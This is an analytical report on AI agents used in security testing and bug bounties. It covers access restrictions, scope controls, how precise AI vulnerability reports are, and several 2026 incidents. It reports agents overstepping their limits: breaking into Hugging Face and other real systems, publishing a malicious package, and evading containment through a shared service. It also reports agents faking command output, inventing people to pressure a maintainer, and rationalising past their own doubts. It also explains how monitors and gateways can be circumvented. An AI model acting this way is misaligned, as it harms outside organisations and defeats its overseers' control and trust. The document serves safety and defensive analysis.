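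Some projects refuse all AI-written reports. Coopersmith (2026), in *Some Changes to GNOME Security Tracking*, relays a decision by the security team of GNOME, which makes desktop software for Linux. The team will stop sending vulnerability reports to projects that refuse AI-written text, because most of the reports it receives now include some. This respects those projects' wishes but leaves their users with whatever flaws the reports described.

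*Please Do Not Ban AI-Assisted Issue Reports* (2026), a post on GNOME's blog site, opposes such bans. It gives the example of a clear, concrete report of a memory leak, written by an AI, and asks why any maintainer would not want it. A reporter could get round a ban by rewording the AI's text, but this wastes time and usually loses detail. The owner decides whether a test is permitted, but ignoring the result could still be unfair to users.

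The harder case is a project that can neither search its own code for vulnerabilities nor keep up with reports from outsiders who do. *ai and software security the slop becomes signal* (2026) acknowledges that an organisation like Mozilla, maker of the Firefox browser, has the resources for constant vigilance, and that large open-source projects can get Anthropic's models free. But "the world is built on a pile of tiny projects", and the failure of one has serious consequences. If outsiders wait for an invitation from someone who maintains a project in their spare time, an attacker may search it first.

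Lbath and colleagues see a role for outsiders, because a confirmed report with a working fix gives a small project some of what a large owner gets from its own scan. Someone still has to review and release the fix. An abandoned project has no one to do this, so none of the advice about how to write reports helps.

### Limits on who gets the strongest models

Restricting the model itself might stop an attacker, but an approval step cannot, and neither can a harness that the attacker controls. In May 2026 Anthropic said it had not released models of the class of Claude Mythos Preview to the public because no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. It said that releasing a similar model without such safeguards would make it much cheaper and easier for almost anyone to exploit flawed software. Anthropic instead gave early access to organisations that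 maintain important software, so that they could repair it first. It planned a general release once it had built stronger safeguards.

OpenAI offers its Defense Factory only to selected partners. Happe and colleagues list OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the companies that practise structured access, which means customers can use a model only through an interface that lets the provider log, filter and cut off their use. For models with offensive skills, they recommend structured access and checks on customers' identities. They do so with some reluctance, because they generally prefer open-weight models for their transparency and their availability to more defenders.

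Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, sees the July break-in at Hugging Face as the best evidence yet that "the imbalance of model availability is hurting our ability to secure our software". The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran without their usual guardrails. Happe and colleagues report that when Hugging Face investigated, its preferred commercial model's safeguards blocked its requests, and the company turned to an open-weight model. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* also argues that guardrails caused trouble on both sides of the incident. A defender studying an attack handles the same code as the attacker, so a filter that checks only the code will often treat them alike.

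Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program checks who users are and lets security professionals use its models without some of the safeguards. This should help people who work in security every day, but it is less useful to an ordinary company that discovers a break-in and has not already applied.

Verification also lets the developer decide who counts as a defender, unless a government decides for it. Happe and colleagues note that American and Chinese companies provide most closed models, and that the US government opposed Anthropic's plan to give more companies access to Mythos. A hospital in a country without a leading AI developer has little say in these decisions.

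Lbath and colleagues doubt that restriction achieves much, given these drawbacks. They conclude that it delays the spread of the skills by only months, and that defenders should assume attackers already have them. Anthropic doesn't really dispute that the delay will be short, because it expected many companies to develop equally capable models soon. The two disagree about how useful the delay is. Even a temporary restriction serves its purpose if owners use the time to repair the most exposed software, but not if the findings pile up unrepaired.

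### Organisations that act on several views

Each arrangement controls a different step, so an organisation can adopt more than one. XBOW advertises "fully autonomous attacks", but its customers set the scope, the testing hours and how far the agent may go in demonstrating a flaw, and can have a person approve the first run. XBOW accepts in *Ethical Considerations in AI-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) that people must still define the scope, approve sensitive actions and own the outcome. Terra Security's *AI Pentesting Guardrails* describes a product that sorts actions into those an agent may take alone, those that need a person's approval and those it may never take. The Cloud Security Alliance insists on human approval and also wants a list of destructive commands that no agent can bypass.

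Despite their slogans, nearly all the makers and their critics therefore agree that a person should decide on rare dangerous actions and that software should block forbidden ones. They disagree about how much oversight the thousands of ordinary steps need, and about who decides which steps are ordinary.

Anthropic combines the other measures. It restricted its strongest model, had partners use it on their own software, and had outside firms confirm the findings from its scan of open-source projects before maintainers received them. These measures can conflict when maintainers ask for unconfirmed findings, and in that case Anthropic follows the maintainers' wishes and skips the human check.

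How much weight each measure deserves depends partly on values, such as how much risk a tester may impose on a stranger's website. But much of the disagreement comes down to four questions of fact:

1. Do agents stay inside their permitted scope? If software limits hold, approving each action adds little except delay. If agents get through them, somebody has to be in a position to notice.
2. Are agents' reports accurate enough to go out without a human check? A reviewer who rejects one report in a hundred is an expensive formality, and one who rejects half is sparing maintainers a great deal of work.
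3. Can owners fix what agents report? If they can't keep up, even a correct report leaves the flaw open, and there is more reason to let owners set the pace.
4. Do access controls keep the tools from attackers? Defenders who are refused a model pay for the restriction at once, so it has to deny attackers something for long enough to matter.

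## Whether agents stay inside their permitted scope

Operators try to keep agents in scope with written instructions and with limits in the surrounding software. Both kinds of control failed in 2026, but in two of the three best-documented incidents the operator had no working limit on where the agent could go.

### Limits in the software

The basic limit is a list of allowed targets that a program can read. A policy might allow testing of a company's main site and its subdomains "except the shop", and someone has to turn those words into exact names and addresses. *Studying LLM Workflows Until They Actually Find Cool Bugs* describes a check that the penetration tester Belt built for bounty hunting. Before each command or web request, a program looks up every host name in a scope file and blocks the action if a name is missing. If there is no scope file, it blocks everything. The program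 passed all 15 of Belt's adversarial tests, but it will still let the agent test a third party's subdomain that the operator has listed by mistake. Checking a command also doesn't show which machines a program will contact once it is running.

A gateway such as XBOW's proxy covers that second gap because it blocks traffic to unlisted addresses from any program. However, it has to cover every route out of the agent's machine, including those through internal services that can reach the internet. It also can't detect whether a request to an approved site opens a stranger's note.

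Short-lived, narrowly scoped credentials limit what an agent can do. The harness issues a token that gives access only to what the task needs and expires after, say, an hour, so a leaked token soon becomes useless. Before July 2026, many of OpenAI's research agents shared one credential for an internal service, and the company withdrew it after agents misused it. Expiry dates on the operator's tokens don't stop an agent from using someone else's password that it finds on the internet.

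An operator can also require approval for types of action that affect outsiders. Jungco, in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests*, recommends human approval for code changes and external communications. A model can do some of the reviewing, which helps when people approve carelessly. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a second model can review any action that needs extra permissions and block it or ask the user. OpenAI ran this reviewer on records from its July incident, and it flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one.

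Rate limits keep an agent from overloading a server and slow down an agent that has strayed out of scope. In one of Anthropic's tests, an agent scanned about 9,000 outside targets. A rate limit would have made that scan much slower, but it would not have stopped a single well-chosen request. Capping the budget for the whole run may do more to keep an agent in scope, because OpenAI found that its agents became more likely to join unauthorised activity the longer they reasoned about a task. Belt's harness stops at $50 and refuses a tool call that the agent keeps repeating unchanged.

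A stop switch ends the run and revokes the agent's credentials, but it can't recall messages the agent has already sent, and a person or an automated system has to trigger it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic version, in which a classifier looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

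Logs don't prevent an agent from leaving its scope, but the operator needs them to tell an owner what the agent did, and the agent must not be able to alter them. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR found faked command output in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts from OpenAI's July incident. All the fakes it found were small tests. OpenAI maintains that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its monitors see. Both accounts can be true if the logs accurately recorded false output. A log kept at the gateway would be harder to falsify, because it records the traffic itself.

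### Instructions and misleading text

A model's instructions are only part of the text that influences what it does. Belt puts adherence to written rules at roughly 70%, compared with 100% for rules that a program enforces. The 70% is one practitioner's estimate, and the 100% means that the agent can't ignore a block, though the program may still miss some out-of-scope requests. Even so, a program that compares an address with a list will give the same answer every time, while a model may change its answer after being stuck for hours.

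According to METR, the instructions given to OpenAI's agents in July allowed them to exploit the target only through one specified flaw and warned that they would fail if they used another approach. The agents discussed this rule extensively and tried hard to get round it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reproduces reasoning in which one agent acknowledged that the attack on Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and could be risky, but continued because of the goal.

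Instructions can still help a great deal. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises out-of-scope infrastructure during the same evaluation. Replacing a lightweight research prompt with the harness and system prompt from Codex could reduce the rate to less than 1% of the baseline. The experiments are preliminary and changed the harness and the prompt together. OpenAI also didn't give the baseline rate, so we can't tell how many violations would remain. If the reduction holds up, every operator should want it, since improving a prompt takes little effort.

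Text on the target can lead an agent out of scope even when its prompt is good. Suppose a page on the note service includes an instruction for testers to check the backup server too, at an address that belongs to another company. An attacker may have planted the instruction, or an employee may have written it years ago for a contractor. The agent reads it while gathering evidence and may treat it as an extension of the scope. In one of Anthropic's tests, a fictional company's files included instructions for new employees to install a software package that did not exist. The agent then published a malicious package under that name in the real public registry.

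Agents can mislead each other too. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, until another agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. In a British government test, an agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. An operator who runs several agents against one target should therefore treat anything one agent leaves behind as untrusted text for the next.

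A harness can label everything from the target as data, as Belt's does, so that the model is less likely to treat it as an instruction. But the model still has to interpret the label. The gateway is better protection because it applies the operator's list even when the model is wrong about the scope. Happe and colleagues point out that interactive tools can be manipulated in the same way, so having a person give the orders doesn't remove the danger.

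### Small error rates over many actions

Even a very reliable agent will eventually stray if it does enough work. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that each action has a probability *q* of leaving the scope and that the actions are independent. The chance of at least one stray in *n* actions is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If an agent strays outside its permitted scope in one action out of 100,000 on average, the operator should expect ten strays over a million actions, and the chance of at least one is about 99.995%. To keep that chance below 1% over the same million actions, the agent could stray no more than about once in 100 million actions.

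Adding a gateway that blocks 999 of every 1,000 out-of-scope actions would cut the expected number that get through from ten to 0.01, with about a 1% chance of even one getting through. This is why it helps to use several limits at once, but the calculation assumes that their failures are unrelated. That assumption doesn't hold if an agent responds to a block by looking for a way round it. If it finds one and tells other agents, they can all use it.

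*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic's monitoring found the model circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its individual responses. That upper limit is ten times the invented rate in the illustration. A response isn't quite the same as an action, and most restrictions have nothing to do with a bounty programme's scope, so the comparison shows only that the invented rate isn't absurdly high.

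### Three tests that reached outsiders

OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, have each published a detailed account of agents that left a security test in 2026.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Turn a known flaw into a working exploit | Break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a secret | Break through a simulated network |
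| Internet access | Blocked, apart from a shared internal service | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| Instruction about scope | Use only the specified flaw | None, but the prompt said there was no internet | None about conduct online |
| Extent | About 700 agents | 6 of 141,006 runs | 10 of 122 runs |
| From first outside activity to discovery | 8 to 19 July | April to 23 July | 25 to 28 July |

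#### OpenAI and Hugging Face

The evaluation, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which the agent must exploit a given flaw and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. They include 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets can't be exploited through the given flaw. The agents rarely gave up. OpenAI had cut them off from the internet and from each other, but they shared an internal service that supplied software packages and could reach the internet. The agents used it to message each other and to get onto the internet.

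METR sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for a total of six days. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began, over 90% quickly took part. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation was scored. They had already worked out how to produce the flags by cheating, but they believed that a further check would disqualify them. OpenAI had never set up that check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

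According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained full control of at least one, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained production credentials. They also took over a customer's application on the cloud provider Modal and stored material in somebody's account at another company. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several chances to prevent the breach. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced the activity to ExploitGym but advised that the run could continue. The agents then overloaded the package service and caused an outage. OpenAI rebuilt the service and restarted its security evaluations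 on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. The alarms had worked, but the people leading the response had not understood what the message board meant, and nobody with the authority to stop the run knew enough to do so.

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that they had already been revoked. OpenAI stopped the evaluation, shut down the research model behind most of the attack and removed the package service from its test environment. It now plans to add several independent layers of containment and to monitor its models' written reasoning more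 closely. The missed warnings are also part of California's case against the company.

METR describes the weaknesses of its account at length. The investigators had six days and more than a thousand very long transcripts, too many to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. They can't rule out that those agents misled them. METR's counts of agents and messages are probably more reliable than its account of motives. METR did not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate or whether similar incidents had happened elsewhere.

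#### Anthropic's July disclosure

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs that broke into the systems of three organisations. An outside company, Irregular, provided the test environment, which had a live internet connection because of a misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic.

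In four of the runs, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's web domain. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published the malicious package, which 15 real systems ran during the hour or so it was available. One belonged to a security company, and the agent used credentials from that system to get further into the company's systems. In the remaining run, a research model compromised an unrelated company's application, then worked out that the target was real and stopped.

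The two other models did not stop. All four Opus runs eventually recognised that the company was real, and none ended the attack for that reason. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay" but then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. Anthropic at first judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It later identified two recurring alignment problems: "biased reasoning", in which Claude disregarded or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and "recklessness" in pursuit of a task. The later assessment is more convincing, because the false statement in the prompt explains why an agent would start attacking a real company but not why Opus continued after recognising that the company was real.

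Anthropic halted its security evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts and notified Irregular and the affected organisations four days later. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything. In a wider search of internal evaluations, Anthropic found no case in which a model had broken through its own sandbox (an isolated test environment) to reach forbidden outside resources. Models had exploited some configuration mistakes but had not compromised outside systems.

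#### The UK AI Security Institute

AISI ran seven models on two simulated networks. The agents had internet access so that they could download tools, and the developers' misuse filters were switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to press a maintainer to accept the change. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless, but the maintainer refused the code.

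The agents had not been "explicitly told what they were prohibited from doing on the internet", according to AISI's technical report, as quoted by the legal news service Out-Law. AISI had assumed that models with alignment training didn't need such instructions. Some of its prompts also contained mistakes that made the task look impossible to solve within scope. But agents misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly, so these mistakes can't be the whole explanation.

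AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic leaving a test machine, and within about an hour it had ended every run and isolated the machines. The alert came from general security monitoring because the evaluation had no live monitoring of its own. AISI found no resulting harm. It is adding real-time monitoring and finer network controls, and will require staff to justify internet access for each evaluation. Requiring approval for messages to outsiders would have stopped the agent from contacting the maintainer.

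### Government websites

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the government didn't hear about it until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". Services Australia's *Report a cyber security system risk*, a policy that covers Medicare's online services, invites people to report flaws but does not allow testing for them, so the agent could not have claimed permission under it.

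In October Anthropic disclosed further cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, and in most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police marked it as spam, and later called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". A bounty programme's owner would also object to such a delay. If an agent strays onto a system and its operator doesn't report it for two months, the system's owner may spend that time investigating the intrusion as a crime.

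### How well the tests predict bounty work

Makers of testing agents can fairly reply that most of these cases came from evaluations, not bounty work. The developers had switched off safeguards to measure what the models could do. Anthropic believes the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour in its July cases. OpenAI's attack also depended on unusual conditions. The company had launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough budget to run for days, and many of their tasks had no legitimate solution. A bounty hunter might run four agents at once, as Belt does, and would not tell them that the internet is a simulation.

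Some of these differences are smaller than they look. Security professionals who pass a developer's checks can use models with fewer safeguards. A well-defended website may contain no serious flaw, so an agent told to find one is in much the same position as an agent given an impossible task. Bounty work also requires a connection to live systems, so its network can't be closed the way OpenAI meant to close its own. The operator may be one person, with no security team to notice unusual traffic overnight.

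The tests are a poor guide to how often a bounty agent would leave its permitted scope. Anthropic found misconduct in about one run in 23,500, while AISI found it in one in 12, and in nine of 43 for Mythos 5 alone. The rates differ by a factor of nearly two thousand, largely because AISI deliberately allowed internet access and counted a wider range of misconduct. A bounty programme with a strict gateway could well have a lower rate than either.

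These cases are a better guide to which limits matter. Anthropic's agents encountered no barrier between them and the internet, and AISI's had internet access by design. Only OpenAI's agents are known to have defeated a barrier meant to contain them. They did it together, through a service their operator had left within reach. This supports the makers' claim that an external limit works better than an instruction, but it does not justify leaving the limit unmonitored, because OpenAI's agents had been testing theirs for weeks.

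Most public evidence on deployed products describes their design. XBOW has described its removal from one HackerOne programme, but that is a single incident. Belt reports perfect scores on his scope tests, but he wrote the tests himself and had no confirmed bounty from the system when he published them. Neither source gives the number of scope violations per engagement (one authorised test for one owner), which a programme owner would need to know.

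### Evidence that would settle the question

Vendors could publish that figure, using gateway logs rather than the agents' own accounts. They would need separate counts for blocked attempts, requests that got through, and forbidden actions on approved sites, such as opening a stranger's note. They would also have to name the model and harness version, because OpenAI's experiment suggests that changing the harness and prompt can alter the rate a hundredfold. The number of engagements and actions also matters. If out-of-scope actions occur independently, a vendor needs about 300,000 actions without one to be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 100,000.

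Owners could check the vendors' figures. If a subdomain is wrongly listed as in scope, the gateway records requests to it as permitted, and the vendor may never learn that they were violations. Whoever runs the subdomain can still find the requests in their own logs. An owner could also set up a harmless decoy server just outside the scope, mention it on a page of the approved site, and count how many agents contact it. Running the same agents with and without a gateway would then show how much of their compliance with the scope comes from the model.

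An agent can reasonably run unattended overnight if the gateways record many attempts but the decoys record no visits. If the decoys do record visits, someone has to be awake to stop the run.

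## Whether reports can go out without a human check

Even when an agent stays within its scope, its reports create work for other people. Somebody has to stop what they are doing, reproduce each claimed flaw and decide whether it is real, and in an open-source project that person is often a volunteer. Whether a human should check reports before they go out depends mostly on precision, the share of delivered reports that describe real flaws. Lbath and colleagues consider precision a good proxy for how much human review an agent's results still need. Where nobody has published a rate for human experts, they set the expert standard at about nine correct results in ten.

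### How precision sets the recipient's workload

If a share *p* of the reports is real, a maintainer reads 1/*p* reports on average for each real flaw. At 5%, roughly the rate curl's maintainers saw before they stopped paying bounties, that is 20 reports. At 94%, it is about 1.06, or one false report for every 16 real ones.

Checking a report takes time even when the report is clear. Carettoni and Trummer recorded an average checking time of about 18 minutes per finding for one web application in *Comparing AI Application Security Testing Platforms*, a study published by the security consultancy Doyensec in May 2026. At that pace, a maintainer spends six hours checking reports for each real flaw at 5% precision, and 19 minutes at 94%. Raising precision saves the most time when precision is low. Going from 5% to 50% spares the maintainer 18 reports per real flaw, while going from 90% to 99%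 spares a tenth of a report.

An agent can judge code very accurately and still produce mostly false reports, because most code has no flaws. *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2025) compares the problem to a 99% accurate test for a rare disease. Suppose an agent examines 10,000 functions, ten of which contain a flaw, and judges each one correctly 99% of the time. It will report about ten real flaws and 100 false ones, so only 9% of its reports will be correct. A second, equally accurate check would leave only about one false report and raise that share to 91%, if its mistakes were independent of the agent's.

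A second check often reduces the number of reports someone has to read by less than the tenfold cut in this example. By PentesterLab's figures, the agent that Thacker and JD added to their bug bounty system to disprove findings only halved it, from five reports per real flaw to two and a half.

### Anthropic's reviewed findings

Anthropic publishes running totals for its search of open-source projects. Its models first produce candidates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as every distinct crash or suspected flaw before anyone has sorted them. Six outside security firms then take some of the candidates, reproduce each one, decide whether it is real, rate its severity and write a report for the maintainer. The dashboard from Anthropic (2026) gives these counts for 2 November 2026:

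| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers directly | 3,225 |

The firms confirmed 94.2% of what they reviewed, which meets Lbath and colleagues' standard for expert precision. But "confirmed" includes duplicates of flaws already reported, and real flaws that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, for instance because they fall outside the project's threat model. A maintainer may regard both as a waste of time. Anthropic says it has to rely on the firms because the maintainers' verdicts come later. It acknowledges that the firms sometimes make mistakes, and considers the number of patches a more reliable, though slow, measure.

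The reviewed findings weren't a random sample either, because Anthropic puts critical and high-severity ones first. The 94.2% is therefore weak evidence about the 31,590 candidates that the firms haven't reviewed. The share of real ones among those could be lower, if severe findings tend to come with stronger demonstrations, or higher, if some findings look severe only because the model exaggerated. If half of the unreviewed candidates were real, the share for the whole list would be 57%.

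As the last row of the table shows, nearly two-thirds of the reports that Anthropic's programme sent to maintainers had not been through the firms' human review, even though people associate the programme with that check. In many cases this was because the maintainers had asked for raw findings.

The count of direct reports has also shrunk. Cornelißen (2026) wrote in *OSS Scanner* in October that maintainers had requested and received almost 5,000 unreviewed reports. In November the figure was 3,225. Anthropic attributes the drop to many findings that turned out to duplicate its others, and to some that it withdrew and stopped counting. The two figures may not cover the same reports, but they suggest that around a third of the unreviewed reports were repeats or mistakes. Anthropic's precision measure doesn't show this, because it counts a duplicate of a real flaw as real.

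VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports about 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, asks how the confirmed share could rise from 90.8% to 94.2% over the same months. Better models could explain the increase, but Anthropic could easily answer the question by publishing how many of the 6,009 were duplicates, which the dashboard's headline figures don't show.

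### OSS Scanner and reports that no person has read

On 8 October 2026 Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that scans a project's code periodically and emails the results to its maintainers. Agents cross-check the findings, but no person looks at them before they go out. The reason, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), is that the company had found more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities in six months and had managed to review about 6,000.

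Projects have to opt in to the service described in Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026). A core maintainer applies and supplies build instructions, and Anthropic decides case by case. It limits the service to established projects that matter to infrastructure and users' security, and considers how exposed the software is to remote attack and how many people depend on it. New projects and copies of existing ones usually don't qualify. The service is meant for teams that already keep up with verified reports of high-severity and critical flaws.

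Cornelißen objects that this helps the projects that need it least. A library that many programs depend on, but that two people maintain after work, still has to wait until a reviewer has time. The objection is fair, but opening the service to that library might make things worse, because two volunteers would struggle more than anyone with a batch of reports of uncertain quality.

Each report explains the suspected flaw and includes a way to reproduce it. Where possible, it also identifies the change that introduced the flaw and proposes a fix. An unreviewed report has no publication deadline, although one may begin if Anthropic later validates the finding. Maintainers therefore don't have to rush to respond to a report that may be wrong, but, as Cornelißen points out, a report of a real flaw can sit unread in an inbox with nobody asking about it. The service's terms make maintainers responsible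 for checking every report and patch, and limit Anthropic's total liability to $1,000.

The main evidence for the quality of these reports is a check of 97 high- and critical-severity findings from 48 projects, described in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026). Penetration testers judged that 85 met Anthropic's standard for an ordinary disclosure. Another 11 were real but duplicated known issues or other findings, and one was false.

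One false report in 97 is a precision of 99% by the definition on Anthropic's dashboard. For a maintainer who wants only new flaws, precision is 88%, or 1.14 reports per new flaw. Even if the sample was random, the result is compatible with a true rate of false reports of up to about 6%. Cornelißen adds that the testers normally check reports on Anthropic's behalf, that they saw an early version of the scanner, and that nobody has published a figure for medium- and low-severity findings, where much of the tedious sorting happens. Anthropic expects precision above 90% for the running service.

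### Verdicts from maintainers and outside testers

Two projects that received OSS Scanner reports had very different experiences. wolfSSL makes a widely used encryption library, and its co-founder Todd Ouska told Anthropic that 72 of the 74 reports (97%) were valid. Five led to CVE records. The rest may have described minor bugs, or the project may have fixed the bugs without requesting a record.

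wolfSSL isn't a typical recipient. wolfSSL had long been running AI scanners on its own code, and reports an average of about 36 hours between receiving a report and delivering a fix. A team like that can dispose of a bad report quickly. Anthropic also chose which maintainers to quote in its announcement.

curl rejected 19 of 34 published OSS Scanner reports as vulnerabilities, according to VulnCheck. On that count a maintainer would read 2.3 reports for each accepted vulnerability. Some of the 19 may have been ordinary bugs worth fixing, so this is a stricter test than wolfSSL's "valid". Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, also credits the scanner with finding "one of the worst curl vulnerabilities reported in the last few years". Reading two reports to get one like that is a good bargain for curl, though perhaps not for a project whose real flaws are all trivial.

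Carettoni and Trummer give a more independent figure for commercial agents. They picked two open-source web applications at random from a list of 442 and ran products from Aikido and XBOW on both. Doyensec's staff then checked every finding by reading the code and, where possible, trying the attack. Aikido's agent reported 51 flaws, 49 of them real, and XBOW's reported 32, 31 of them real.

One of Aikido's false reports shows how convincing such mistakes can be. The agent claimed that an attacker could take over accounts by altering part of a web request to make the emailed sign-in link lead to the attacker's site. This is a well-known type of flaw, and the agent rated it high severity. But the application never used that part of the request to build the link.

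Aikido sponsored the study and had a say in its constraints, but not in collecting or presenting the results. The study covered two applications, which are too few for a general ranking. XBOW's figure also may not measure an agent working alone. For one application, XBOW delivered its report five days after the scan ended, and the report's totals were inconsistent. Carettoni and Trummer couldn't tell whether this was a software error or whether someone had edited the findings.

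*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* reports that an agent called ARTEMIS found nine valid flaws and did better than nine of ten human testers, but only 82% of its submissions were valid. The study also found that agents had higher false-positive rates than people.

| Reports | Who judged them | Share judged real | Reports per real flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
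| Anthropic's reviewed findings | Firms working for Anthropic | 94.2% | 1.06 |
| OSS Scanner, sample of 97 | Testers working for Anthropic | 99% | 1.01 |
| OSS Scanner at wolfSSL | The project | 97% | 1.03 |
| OSS Scanner at curl | The project | 44% (as vulnerabilities) | 2.3 |
| Aikido on two applications | Doyensec | 96% | 1.04 |
| XBOW on two applications | Doyensec | 97% | 1.03 |
| ARTEMIS | The study's authors | 82% | 1.22 |

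XBOW's 2025 reports on HackerOne had a precision of 72% after its staff had reviewed them. The best current agents can achieve precision above 90%. The lowest figure in the table comes from curl, where the project's owner decided what counted as a vulnerability.

### Real flaws with the wrong severity

Maintainers' remaining complaints are mostly about severity and context. Anthropic acknowledges that OSS Scanner can overstate severity and get a project's security assumptions wrong in its reports. For example, an agent may accurately report that an administrator of the note service can read every note, but be mistaken in calling this a flaw, because the owner trusts administrators.

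In May 2026 Anthropic released figures for 1,752 findings that Claude Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. Reviewers judged 90.6% of them real, but only 62.4% both real and high or critical. A maintainer who relied on the model's ratings to find serious flaws would therefore have read, on average, 1.6 reports for each real one.

Other reviewers also found that agents tend to rate severity too high. Of 27 Mythos findings discussed in Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, 14 had the wrong severity, and the model had rated 13 of those too high. Doyensec's staff changed the severity ratings of 25 of the 80 real findings in their study, lowering 23. Carettoni and Trummer attribute this largely to context. For instance, the Photoview agent treated leaked file paths and picture titles as more sensitive than they were.

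When a maintainer has more reports than they can handle, thirty medium flaws wrongly rated "high" can delay work on a critical one. OSS Scanner lets maintainers specify in advance which inputs to treat as hostile and how to rate severity, which should help. It won't help projects that have never written down their assumptions, and many small ones haven't.

### The reviewer's time and attention

Human review is the slowest step in Anthropic's process, and it is falling further behind. Between early October and 2 November, the list of candidates grew by several thousand, while the number reviewed grew by a few hundred. At that rate, the firms would need years to clear the backlog, even if the models stopped finding new candidates today.

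Better organisation might help a little. At Doyensec's rate of 18 minutes per candidate, reviewing the remaining 31,590 would take about 9,500 hours, or roughly a year's work for five people. Anthropic's firms evidently need much longer, probably because they have to get hundreds of unfamiliar projects running and write the reports.

Review also becomes less useful as agents improve. To spare a maintainer one false report, a reviewer has to read an average of 1/(1 − *p*) reports, where *p* is the agent's precision. This is barely more than one report at 5% precision, between five and six at 82%, and about 17 at 94.2%. Having a paid professional check 17 reports may still be worthwhile to save a volunteer 18 minutes, particularly if the reviewer also removes duplicates and corrects the severity. It no longer seems worthwhile if a serious flaw waits three months in the queue meanwhile.

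Owners may also ignore unconfirmed findings. *Nearly half of big firms shelve or close vulnerability findings* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a survey of 214 experts in which nearly half of large companies closed or shelved unverified findings. Sending reports sooner doesn't help if the recipient shelves them. In a pilot described in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026), GitHub and Microsoft instead reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked reports for six projects.

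All of this assumes that reviewers notice false reports, which research in other fields gives some reason to doubt. In a 2012 review of automation bias (the tendency to defer to a machine's advice), Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt pooled studies of software that advises doctors. They found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by about a quarter. Rare errors are also harder to spot. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searching cluttered images for tools missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

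At 94% precision, few reports are false. If Anthropic's reviewers had missed 30% of the false ones through inattention, the true precision would be about 91%, which would hardly change the maintainer's workload. Inattention is therefore a weak reason to distrust the published figure. It is a better reason to doubt that the review is worth the reviewers' time, since they would be letting through nearly a third of the false reports they are meant to stop.

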